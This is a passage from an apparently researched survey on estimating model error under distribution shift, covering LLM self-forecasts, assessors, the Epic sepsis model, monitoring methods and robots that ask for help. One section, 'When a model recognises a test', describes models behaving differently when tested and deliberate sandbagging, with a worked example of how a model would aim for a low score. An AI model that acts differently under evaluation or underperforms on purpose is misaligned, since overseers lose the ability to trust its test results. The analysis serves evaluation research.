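Forecasts made during the work were no more useful. Kaddour and colleagues had the second agent read the record of the attempt when it was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. The average forecast for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, while its true success rate was 27%. The forecast fell slightly more on tasks that the model went on to solve (46 points) than on tasks that it failed (38 points), so stopping every attempt whose forecast dropped sharply would have stopped many attempts that would have succeeded.

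Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend in several Claude models. They asked ten models to forecast their own success after every tool call on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another collection of software repairs. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. AUROC was significantly higher at the end than at the first step for four of the ten models. Models with extended reasoning did no better than those without it. The two studies used different models and tasks. Barkan and colleagues also had the agent doing the work make the forecasts, while the other study used a second agent. Any of these differences could explain the opposite trends in confidence.

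Both studies show that agents were badly overconfident on long tasks. Neither study compares the same forecasts on familiar and unfamiliar repairs, so they don't show how much of the overconfidence comes from distribution shift.

Using several models does not solve the problem either. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the three models forecast before each attempt whether the task would succeed. Counting any forecast above 50% as a prediction of success, the models agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. All three were optimistic about the same tasks. This is an extreme case of the shared mistakes that make error estimates based on agreement between models unreliable.

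### Assessors trained on past results

An assessor does not need a model's reports about itself, but its forecasts have to carry over from old tasks to new ones. To test this, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained 12 simple assessors for each of 41 language models on questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and tested the assessors on others from the same set. Most were only slightly better or worse than guessing. The best reached an AUROC of about 0.7.

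They also measured the share of questions that a user could accept while keeping the error below a chosen limit. Suppose an assessor ranks 1,000 questions, and the language model gets 38 of the top 400 wrong, an error of 9.5%. If accepting any more questions would push the error above 10%, the score at a 10% limit is 40%.

Some pairs of model and assessor scored well at a limit of 20%, but this limit was lenient, since the best language model was right on 75% of all questions. The share fell sharply at 10% and 5%, and it was close to zero for every pair at stricter limits. When the researchers applied the same assessors to BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, the scores fell further, and calibration worsened most. Different pairs scored best on these tasks than on MMLU-Pro, so a developer could not have relied on MMLU-Pro results to choose the best pair for them.

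These assessors worked from numerical summaries of the text, and some of their mistakes suggest they relied on superficial features. When one version of GPT-4o answered correctly despite the assessor's lowest predictions, the questions were very long, and many were about law or engineering. When it answered wrongly despite the assessor's highest predictions, the questions were short and often looked straightforward.

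Zhou and colleagues tried to replace such features with a description of what each question demands. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model rates each question on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and atypicality, from 0 to 5 or more. A puzzle about overlapping categories might get 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other people.
2. A further rating records how hard it is to guess the answer, since multiple-choice questions are easier to get right by luck.
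3. An assessor learns from the 19 ratings and the language model's past results to predict the probability of success on a new question.

They built assessors for 15 language models, using 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. For comparison, they trained one assessor on averaged word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent word meanings, and fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter language model as another. The table gives the AUROC and then the calibration error in percentage points, averaged over the 15 models and weighted toward the more accurate ones.

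| Assessor | New questions, familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 ratings | 0.839, 1.1 | 0.810, 2.2 | 0.747, 3.7 |
| Word vectors | 0.805, 3.2 | 0.740, 4.7 | 0.480, 11.4 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.840, 4.3 | 0.788, 7.5 | 0.692, 12.1 |

The fine-tuned model separated successes from failures as well as the ratings did on familiar tasks, but the ratings were clearly better on new benchmarks, where word vectors did worse than guessing. This is some of the best evidence that forecasts of a language model's success can still work when the task changes. Training the assessor took four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics card for the fine-tuned model, although the ratings still cost money.

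The method assumes that questions with the same 19 ratings have the same chance of success, whichever benchmark they come from, which is close to the covariate shift assumption. This fails if a new task depends on an ability missing from the list, such as navigation, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge they left out. They attribute most of the loss on new benchmarks to training questions that do not cover every combination of demands. They also had few questions hard enough for the best models to fail. The AUROC for OpenAI's o1 reasoning model fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.882 to 0.826.

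Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version published in *Nature*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting the success of models such as GPT-4o, and says the method works even on unfamiliar tasks. For comparison, GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly in the 2025 results, so a forecaster that always predicted success would have been right 71% of the time.

### From one question to a whole task set

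The 2016 request was for a model's performance on a distribution, such as its score on a set of tasks. Averaging the forecasts for the individual tasks gives a forecast of the score, with an error equal to the overconfidence reported above. GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, overestimated its score on the 100 repairs by 39 points after seeing its own solutions. By Hoeffding's inequality, a developer who graded ten randomly chosen repairs would get an error bound with a margin of about 39 points at 95% confidence, so even ten labels are more useful than that forecast.

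A forecast can be good for the whole set and poor for individual tasks, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Calibration error limits how large the error for the whole set can be. To calculate it, researchers sort the forecasts into groups. If group b contains a share s of the tasks, with an average forecast f and a success rate a, then

calibration error = Σ s |f − a| ≥ |Σ s f − Σ s a| = |average forecast − actual score|.

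For GPT-5.2-Codex's predictions after the attempt, the calibration error was 42 points and the error in the forecast score was 39 points. For o1 on new benchmarks, the assessor with 19 ratings had a calibration error of 1.5 points, so its average forecast over those questions was very accurate, though it was much worse at identifying which questions o1 would get wrong. Its forecast for any one benchmark could be further off, because the 1.5-point figure combines results from all of them.

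Developers cannot use this inequality to bound the error on a new task set, because they would need the correct answers to measure the calibration error there. Like an average miss, the inequality also does not show the direction of the error.

Kadavath, Barkan, Kaddour, Zhou and their colleagues all report point estimates, with no bound and no violation rate. Pacchiardi and colleagues come closer to a bound, because their users choose a limit on the error. But they calculate their score with a cut-off that meets this limit on the test questions, which requires the correct answers to those questions. A user with a new task set would have to choose the cut-off on old questions, and the error on the accepted new ones could then exceed the limit. Counting how often this happens would give a violation rate, and the researchers already have the results needed to do this for 38 of their models.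 However, all 38 share a single target dataset, so the count would test only one shift.

The data collected by Zhou and colleagues would support a better test. For each of the 63 tasks, researchers could forecast a model's score from the other tasks, add a margin large enough to cover most of the forecast errors on those tasks, and check whether the true error exceeded the resulting bound. If there were no violations in 63 independent trials, the true violation rate would be below 4.8% with 95% confidence. If only the 20 benchmarks count as independent, the limit rises to 15%, as calculated earlier for 20 shifts.

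### When a model recognises a test

Every forecast in these experiments is about how a model performs while being tested. If a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, testing itself causes a distribution shift.

Suppose a coding model checks its work carefully whenever a task looks like a benchmark, perhaps because the instructions are unusually tidy. It solves 70% of such tasks but only 50% of equally difficult requests from customers. An assessor trained on its test results will predict a 70% success rate on the customers' requests. More test results won't correct this, because the model checks its work carefully on those tests too.

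If the assessor sees only the difficulty of a task, the covariate shift assumption is false, because the same input has a different chance of success in a test than in use. If the assessor also sees the signs of a test, the assumption may hold, but no source example looks like a customer's request. The importance weights are therefore infinite, and the test results provide no information about performance in use.

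Barkan and colleagues told the models in their agent experiment that the evaluation concerned the accuracy of their forecasts rather than their success at the task. The models were still overconfident. Their forecasts could be better or worse when they aren't told that calibration matters.

Kaddour and colleagues measured how much the framing of a request can change a forecast, though they did not study whether models recognise tests. They gave the same models the same proposed repairs and asked for either an ordinary review or a search for bugs. Asking for a search for bugs lowered the average forecast by 13 points for GPT-5.2-Codex, 15 for Gemini 3 Pro and 14 for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who measured GPT-5.2-Codex's overconfidence with the bug-hunting prompt would subtract 26 points from its forecasts. If users then asked for an ordinary review, the corrected forecasts would still be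 13 points too high.

A model could also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Barkan and colleagues point out that hitting a particular low score requires accurate self-knowledge. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 questions but believes it can solve 90, including those 60. To score 45, it picks half of the 90 at random, answers them as well as it can and deliberately fails the rest. On average it gets only 30 right. Barkan and colleagues expect that the models they tested would score far enough below their target for evaluators to notice. Better calibration would make a model's forecasts more useful to its operators but would also remove this sign of sandbagging.

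## Deployed systems, and bounds corrected by late or few labels

In a deployed system, unlike in a benchmark, correct labels may arrive weeks late, cover only some cases, or follow a different definition from the developer's. A sepsis predictor used at hundreds of American hospitals shows how much this can matter.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, released a model that rates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83; random guessing scores 0.5.

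*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63. It raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

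An overall error rate would have been misleading here. The 1,709 missed cases and 6,128 false alerts give an error rate of 20%, while a model that never raised an alert would have an error rate of only 7%, even though it would miss every case. A hospital therefore needs separate figures for missed cases and false alerts.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures may come from the labels. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and excluded alerts that came after clinicians had already acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. No estimator based on unlabelled patients would have exposed this difference,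 because it would have treated Epic's labels as correct.

Epic disputed the study, saying the researchers had ignored the tuning that hospitals need to do before deployment (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Tuning the alert threshold would have changed the numbers of alerts and missed cases, but not the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold.

Later research supports the concern about timing. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model was no more accurate than a coin toss when it had only data from before patients received treatment or tests. The model may have been picking up doctors' suspicions from the tests and drugs they ordered. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to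 0.83 in external tests.

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. The second version did better than the original at every site. The table gives the results with alerts set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

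| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 in three other tests of this version, so its figures were much closer this time. But a new hospital could not use them to predict where its own AUROC would fall between 0.82 and 0.92, or to choose a threshold. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients. In August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used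 the first.

### Label-free estimates on medical data

Recent work on estimators that use no target labels has begun to address rare conditions. Li and Kamnitsas note that models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. A single adjustment can correct the average confidence while leaving both errors in place. Their tool, MOVAL, therefore adjusts confidence separately for each class until it matches the model's accuracy on labelled source data. This lets it estimate sensitivity (the share of ill patients the model detects) as well as accuracy. In tests on natural and medical images, its estimation error on real-world classification tasks was 43% lower than that of earlier methods. The estimates have no error bound, and they depend on the adjustments remaining correct on the target data.

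*Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) addresses the easier problem of ranking six chest X-ray models for use at a new hospital. Over three shifts between hospitals, the correlation between estimated and true rankings reached 0.943. With six models and no ties, this means that one pair of adjacent models was in the wrong order. Such a ranking would help a hospital choose a model, but the best of the six might still be too inaccurate to use.

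Other monitors test whether the data have changed at all. In the peer-reviewed study *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) applied 30 artificial changes, such as blur and noise, to images for two chest X-ray classifiers. A monitor of the classifiers' internal features raised an alarm in 97% of tests, compared with 52% for a monitor of their raw output scores. When the researchers altered the features only in directions that the classifiers ignore, the feature monitor raised an alarm all six times, although the outputs had not changed. Neither classifier met the study's own standard for accuracy on the new images, so the results are about monitoring methods rather than clinical safety.

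Badea and colleagues cite similar evidence from practice. In a large series of real chest X-rays, monitors of the data detected changes that did not appear in the model's overall performance. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe how the Mayo Clinic monitors the 17 radiology algorithms it has deployed, and note that few others have documented practical experience. According to *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, hospitals mostly check radiology systems after the fact, against radiologists' manual labels.

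### How many labels an audit needs

An auditor who labels m randomly chosen target cases can bound the target error with the formula for the case without shift. For a margin of 5 points at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives

m = ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 600.

An interval with a margin of 5 points on both sides takes about 740 labels.

Langford's exact binomial calculation needs fewer labels. With 300 labels, its upper bound is within 5 percentage points of the observed error, whatever that error is. If the observed error is about 8%, 150 labels are enough, since 12 mistakes in 150 give a bound of 12.7%.

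The number of labels needed doesn't depend on how many cases the system handles, so a hospital with 5,000 scans a year needs about as many as one with 5 million. But separate bounds for ten hospitals require ten audits, and a new scanner requires another.

Audits require checking more cases when a condition is rare. To bound the share of sepsis cases a model misses, with a margin of 5 percentage points, the auditor needs 600 patients with sepsis. At the sepsis rate in the 2021 study, finding that many means checking about 9,000 random hospitalisations.

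### Active testing

*Active testing* reduces the number of labels needed by choosing which cases to label. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) introduced the framework and showed how to remove the bias that this choice creates. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) describes the standard setup as a large pool of unlabelled cases and a small labelling budget. The method can use each new label to decide which case to label next.

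A simple version chooses all the cases in advance. Suppose a classifier has processed 10,000 images and was unsure about 1,000 of them. The auditor labels 50 of the unsure cases and finds 20 mistakes, then labels 150 of the confident cases and finds 3. Simply counting mistakes gives an error of 23/200, or 11.5%, which is too high because the auditor oversampled the difficult cases. Each unsure case stands for 20 images and each confident case for 60, so the corrected estimate is

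(20 × 20 + 3 × 60) / 10,000 = 5.8%.

If those error rates are typical, the estimate has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Random sampling would need about 355 labels instead of 200 to reach the same standard error.

The saving depends on knowing roughly where the mistakes are, which is difficult after a shift. Suppose the model was wrong on 900 of the 9,000 confident cases, and the auditor labelled only 10 of the 9,000. The auditor would have a 35% chance of finding no mistakes in that group. The estimate would still be correct on average over many audits, but an auditor who found none would badly underestimate the error. Labelling a reasonable number of confident cases guards against this. Kossen and colleagues demonstrated their method on standard image datasets, which provide less evidence about unfamiliar failures.

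### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* combines a few labels with predictions for many unlabelled cases. *PERRY* (2025) describes the general estimator, which has one term for the predictions and another that corrects their bias. Applied to a classifier's error, it is

estimated error = average predicted error on the unlabelled cases + average of (actual error − predicted error) on the labelled cases.

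The predicted error can come from the classifier's own confidence. Suppose the predicted error averages 12% on 100,000 unlabelled scans. On 400 randomly chosen scans that radiologists have labelled, it averages 11%, but the classifier got 17% wrong. The predictions are 6 points too low on the labelled scans, so the estimated error is 12% + 6% = 18%.

The 400 labels alone would give an estimate of 17%, with a 95% margin of about 3.7 points. If subtracting the predictions halves the variance, the margin falls to about 2.6 points, the same as with 800 labels and no predictions. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) confirmed in experiments that the gain increases as labels become easier to predict. Uninformative predictions provide no gain, and noisy ones can make the basic estimator less precise.

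The labels correct the average bias of the predictions, so even a badly overconfident classifier can still be useful. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) tested intervals based on uncorrected predictions on several real tasks, and they missed the true value in every one.

The 400 labelled scans have to come from the target, not the old scanner. The usual intervals also rely on a normal approximation that can be poor with few labels, so they lack the guarantee that Hoeffding's inequality gives at every sample size.

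### Checking a deployed model repeatedly

An audit gives a bound for one point in time, but operators usually want to keep checking. If they test a healthy model every month with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent tests.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a chosen probability. Operators can look after every label and stop whenever they like without raising the chance of a false alarm. The procedure works as follows:

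1. Use labelled source data to calculate an upper bound on the source error.
2. Choose how large an increase in error is tolerable.
3. As target labels arrive, update a lower bound on the target error.
4. Raise an alarm if this lower bound exceeds the source bound plus the tolerance.

If the error stays within the tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, even when the data shift. The method does not assume covariate shift or label shift. The loss must have a maximum value, as it does when counting mistakes, and the cases must be independent, but their distribution can keep changing.

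Suppose the model made 160 mistakes on 2,000 source examples, the tolerance is 5 points and δ is 5%, split equally between source and target. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the source error at 11%, and adding the tolerance gives an alarm level of 16%. The operator uses a crude confidence sequence, checking after every 100 target labels. The kth check has a failure probability of 2.5% divided by k(k + 1), so the total failure probability across checks never exceeds 2.5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

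If the observed target error is 30%, the lower bound is 15.2% after 100 labels and 18.3% after 200, which is high enough to raise the alarm. At an observed error of 20%, raising the alarm takes about 3,500 labels. At 15%, the alarm will probably never be raised, even though the error has risen by 7 points, because the source bound has its own margin. Podkopaev and Ramdas use tighter bounds that detect harmful shifts sooner. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also finds that the expected detection delay is shorter when the shift does more harm.

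When the distribution keeps changing, the method tracks the average error since monitoring began, so a long period of low error can hide a recent rise. If a model had an error of 8% on its first 10,000 labelled cases and 30% afterwards, the average would take about 5,700 more cases to pass 16%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. Such a detector will eventually raise false alarms, so its users consider the average time between them.

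*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) adds model predictions to this kind of monitoring while controlling false alarms. In all these methods, the absence of an alarm may only mean that few labels have arrived. An operator who wants evidence that the error is low can use the same technique to calculate a running upper bound on the error.

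### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use incoming labels to adjust the size of prediction sets. Unlike weighted conformal prediction, their method makes no assumption about the shift. Suppose the sets should miss the correct answer 10% of the time, so α = 0.1. The method replaces α with a working level α_t and updates it after each label:

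α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 if it did not, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers the working level, which makes the next set larger or leaves it unchanged. With α_1 = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the value used by Gibbs and Candès, two misses followed by a success give:

| Step | Working level | Result | Next working level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | Miss | 0.1000 + 0.005 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.0955 |
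| 2 | 0.0955 | Miss | 0.0955 + 0.005 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.0910 |
| 3 | 0.0910 | Success | 0.0910 + 0.005 × (0.1 − 0) = 0.0915 |

It takes nine successes to reverse one miss, so the working level is steady only when the sets miss one case in ten.

Gibbs and Candès proved that after T steps, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (Tγ).

With these settings, the limit on the gap after T labelled cases is 181/T, which is 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 points after 10,000. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 points takes 3,620 cases, or about ten years at one a day. A step size of 0.05 reduces this to 380 cases but makes the sets fluctuate more.

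The guarantee holds for any sequence of data, even one chosen by an adversary, because the working level can't drift far below zero or above one. Once it falls below zero, the set includes every possible answer and cannot miss, so the level rises again. If it exceeds one, the set is empty and always misses, so the level falls.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average error rate. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this weaker than the usual conformal guarantee. For example, if a fifth of patients arrived at night, prediction sets that missed the correct answer for half of them and never missed during the day would meet the 10% target. The average would be of little use to a patient who arrived at night.

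Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on stock prices, predicting the next day's volatility. For the four stocks they present, coverage over two-year periods stayed close to 90%, varying no more than expected by chance. With a fixed level, coverage moved far from 90%, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They chose these four from 12 stocks because the fixed level had clearly failed on them, but they report that the adaptive method did well on all 12. Stock prices suit the method because each prediction can be checked the next day.

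### Late, missing and selective labels

Many systems have to wait longer for labels. Suppose a hospital scans 50 patients a day and confirms each diagnosis after 30 days. A new scanner raises the model's error rate to 30%. The crude monitor needs 200 labels from the new scanner, so it has to wait 34 days. By then, the hospital has scanned about 1,700 patients and the model has made about 500 mistakes. Podkopaev and Ramdas's guarantee against false alarms still holds when labels come late, but it doesn't limit how many mistakes the model makes before an alarm.

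If conditions change every two weeks and labels take four weeks to arrive, every label describes conditions that have already changed. Even immediate labels may not help with a short shift. If adaptive conformal sets start missing 30% of cases, the working level initially falls by only 0.001 per case on average. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.05 would take at least 50 cases, so a shift lasting 30 cases would end before the sets had changed much. An operator who needs a bound during such a shift has to make assumptions about the shift, as with methods that use no target labels.

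Waiting doesn't help if some labels never arrive. Suppose doctors test 200 of 1,000 patients, and a model's predictions are wrong for 10% of those tested. Its error on all 1,000 could be anywhere from 2% to 82%, because nobody knows the outcomes of the other 800. The doctors probably tested the patients who looked most ill, so the error rate on the rest may differ.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) studies this problem together with covariate shift, using records from intensive-care units. The researchers trained a model at one hospital and estimated its performance at three others, where they knew an outcome only if clinicians had ordered the relevant laboratory test. They warn that correcting for the missing labels alone or the shift alone can misrepresent performance. They could not check which estimates were right because the missing outcomes remained unknown.

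A system can also determine which labels its operators get. If software reports chest X-rays as normal and no radiologist reads them, its missed diagnoses stay hidden. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of these X-rays. If they read 600 and correctly found nothing wrong in any of them, then with 95% confidence, at most 0.5% of all the "normal" X-rays would have abnormalities that the software missed.

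Predictions can change the labels. In the 2026 sepsis study, a case counted as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert could prompt those orders, and the prediction could then be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's measured accuracy. They consider a large effect less likely because sepsis rates stayed the same after the new version was introduced, and because the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. The definition also excludes patients with sepsis whom nobody treated, so the study could not count the model's failures on them.

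### What field cases can show

Benchmarks usually keep the definition of a correct answer fixed, so they could not have revealed the disagreement over when sepsis begins. Field studies also show how a system depends on the work around it. For example, the second Epic model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria before the model could give a reliable score. The researchers excluded these cases, so the AUROC of 0.82 does not measure the model's performance on them.

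It is much harder to learn from a field study why performance differed. The model did better at the two health systems where more sepsis began in the emergency department. Those systems also had lower sepsis rates and included community or safety-net hospitals, while the other two sites were specialist referral centres. Each site had fine-tuned its own copy of the model. Wong and colleagues suggest several explanations, but four sites are too few to separate them.

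Several changes can also happen at once in a single hospital, a case that *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* addresses. For example, a hospital might admit older patients in the same month that a laboratory starts reporting a test in different units. Labels would show that the error had risen, but not how much each change contributed. To find out, the hospital could convert the units back and rerun the model on the same patients.

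The effect of the sepsis definition is easier to isolate, because researchers can relabel the same patients without changing the model's scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* examines this effect for the Epic model. A similar comparison on the 2021 data could show how much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from the definition and how much from the patients.

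## Experiments with agents that act on their own error estimates

Consider a hypothetical robot that carries out spoken commands and uses an estimate of its own error to decide whether to act. A correct action is worth 1 and a wrong one costs 9. Asking a person to confirm the command is worth 0.4, because the job gets done but the person loses time. If the robot is wrong with probability e, acting is worth on average

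(1 − e) × 1 − e × 9 = 1 − 10e.

Acting is therefore better than asking only if the error is at most 6%.

One version of the robot has a point estimate of 5% for its error, so it acts. Another version acts only when its error bound is at most 6%. Its bound is 12%, so it asks. The table shows how much each version loses compared with the better choice.

| True error | Value of acting | Value of asking | Loss with the estimate | Loss with the bound |
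|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 12% | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

The loss from wrongly trusting the estimate is six times the loss from needless caution, but acting on the estimate is still better on average than following the bound if the chance that the error is 12% rather than 5% is below one in seven. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) shows more generally that an agent maximizing its average payoff needs probabilities, while one trying to avoid bad outcomes needs a set of outcomes to guard against.

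A cautious robot also needs a lot of data before it can act. If its observed error rate is 5%, it needs about 15,000 labelled commands to put an upper bound on its true error rate at 6% with 95% confidence using Hoeffding's inequality, or about 1,600 using the exact binomial calculation.

### Why a bound on the average does not cover chosen cases

Suppose the robot has a valid error bound of 6% over all commands, but acts on only 30% of them and asks about the rest. Out of 1,000 commands, it would get up to 60 wrong if it acted on them all. It acts on 300, and all 60 mistakes could be among them, which is an error of 20%. Acting on these commands is then worth −1 on average. In general,

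error on the chosen cases ≤ average error ÷ share of cases chosen.

To guarantee an error of at most 6% on the chosen 30%, the robot would need an overall bound of 1.8%.

This *selection effect* can also help. If the robot acts on clear commands and asks about unclear ones, its error rate on the commands it acts on may be far below 6%. The effect is dangerous when whatever makes the robot choose to act also makes it wrong. For example, background music might make it confidently hear the same command again and again.

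As the robot searches through more plans, it calculates more bounds, and at least one is more likely to be wrong, as with repeated checks on a deployed model. A plan with too low a bound looks safer than it is, so the robot is more likely to pick it. With 20 plans, requiring 99.75% confidence for each bound keeps the chance of any false bound below 5%. With Hoeffding's inequality, this makes each margin 1.4 times as wide as it would be at 95% confidence.

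### How actions change the data

An agent's actions affect which cases it meets next. A robot that mishears "kitchen" as "garage" may have to interpret its next command over car engine noise, which its test data may not include. Mistakes also accumulate. If each command has an independent 6% chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake in ten commands is 46%.

The outcome can depend on the agent's action. For example, a patient's recovery depends on the treatment, but medical records contain only the outcome of the treatment the patient received. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends guarantees for cautious decisions to such cases, so that the guarantees cover the outcome of the action the agent chooses.

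### Other ways to respond

An agent often has more options than acting or asking. Amodei and colleagues suggested gathering information and experimenting when the stakes are low, and noted that there may be no time to ask a person. The next table adds some invented options for the robot:

- Moving closer to the speaker costs 0.05 and cuts the error to a quarter.
- A reversible trial, such as picking up an object before throwing it away, costs 0.1 and reveals 80% of mistakes while they are still harmless.
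- A conservative policy of obeying only harmless commands is worth 0.2.

| Response | Value if the error is 5% | Value if the error is 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Ask a person | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Move closer, then act | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Try it reversibly first | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Fall back on harmless commands | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

Moving closer is the best option at either error rate, so the robot's choice doesn't depend on which rate is correct. If the robot's only alternative to acting is the conservative policy, it should act at error rates of up to 8% instead of 6%. The error rate an agent can accept therefore depends on its other options as well as on how bad a failure would be.

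### Robots that ask for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person what to do. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

1. A language model proposes four possible next actions, such as putting the plastic bowl or the metal bowl in the microwave. The system adds a fifth option for anything not listed.
2. The model gives each option a probability.
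3. The system keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold, which the researchers set using 400 labelled scenarios.
4. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, a person chooses from the remaining options, or stops the robot if none of them is right.

In tasks with several steps, each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore treat each whole task as one example and score it by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct action at any step. A threshold below this score keeps the correct action at every step.

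In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which the model knew. The researchers ran 50 trials with a target success rate of 75%. They compared KnowNo with a method that adds options, most probable first, until their total probability reaches a fixed threshold. They set the threshold so that the method's planning success matched KnowNo's.

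| Method | Tasks completed | Steps with help | Tasks with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Adding up probabilities | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Never asking | 38% | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo succeeded about as often as the other method while asking fewer questions, and nearly twice as often as a robot that never asked. But it still needed help on almost every task. Its success rate of 74% was close to the target, although 50 trials are too few to rule out a true rate as low as about 62%.

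The selection effect applies here too. The robot worked without help on only 8% of tasks, or four out of 50. The target allows the robot to fail 25% of tasks, so it could have failed all four and still met the target. The guarantee is therefore weak evidence of how reliable the robot is when it decides not to ask for help.

In a second experiment, KnowNo planned tasks for a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target success rate of 85%. It chose a correct plan in 87% of trials, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee doesn't cover failures in carrying out a plan. The researchers also tested the planning with GPT-3.5, a worse model that was biased towards the last two options. The success rate of the plans stayed at 87%, but the rate of asking for help rose from 67% to 86%.

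These guarantees hold when new scenarios come from the same distribution as the 400 used for calibration and people answer correctly. Either condition could fail if someone moves the robot to a different kitchen.

### Predicting failure in time to stop

Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, trained neural networks to predict from a robot's camera images whether its current attempt would fail. They bounded the share of attempts on which this prediction is wrong, counting both missed failures and false alarms. With probability at least 1 − δ,

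prediction error ≤ training error + √( (KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ),

where N is the number of training environments and KL measures how far training moved the predictor from a reference fixed on separate data. With 10,000 environments and δ = 1%, the square root is at least 2.2 percentage points.

The experiments used a drone that avoids obstacles and a robot arm that picks up mugs. The drone needed half a second to stop, so the network had to predict a crash at least that far ahead. In the harder drone test, some obstacles were hidden behind others. The arm used three policies of different quality.

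| Task | Attempts that fail in simulation | Bound on wrong predictions | Wrong predictions on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, scattered obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 2 of 15 |
| Arm, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 2 of 30 |
| Arm, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 4 of 30 |
| Arm, worst policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 4 of 30 |

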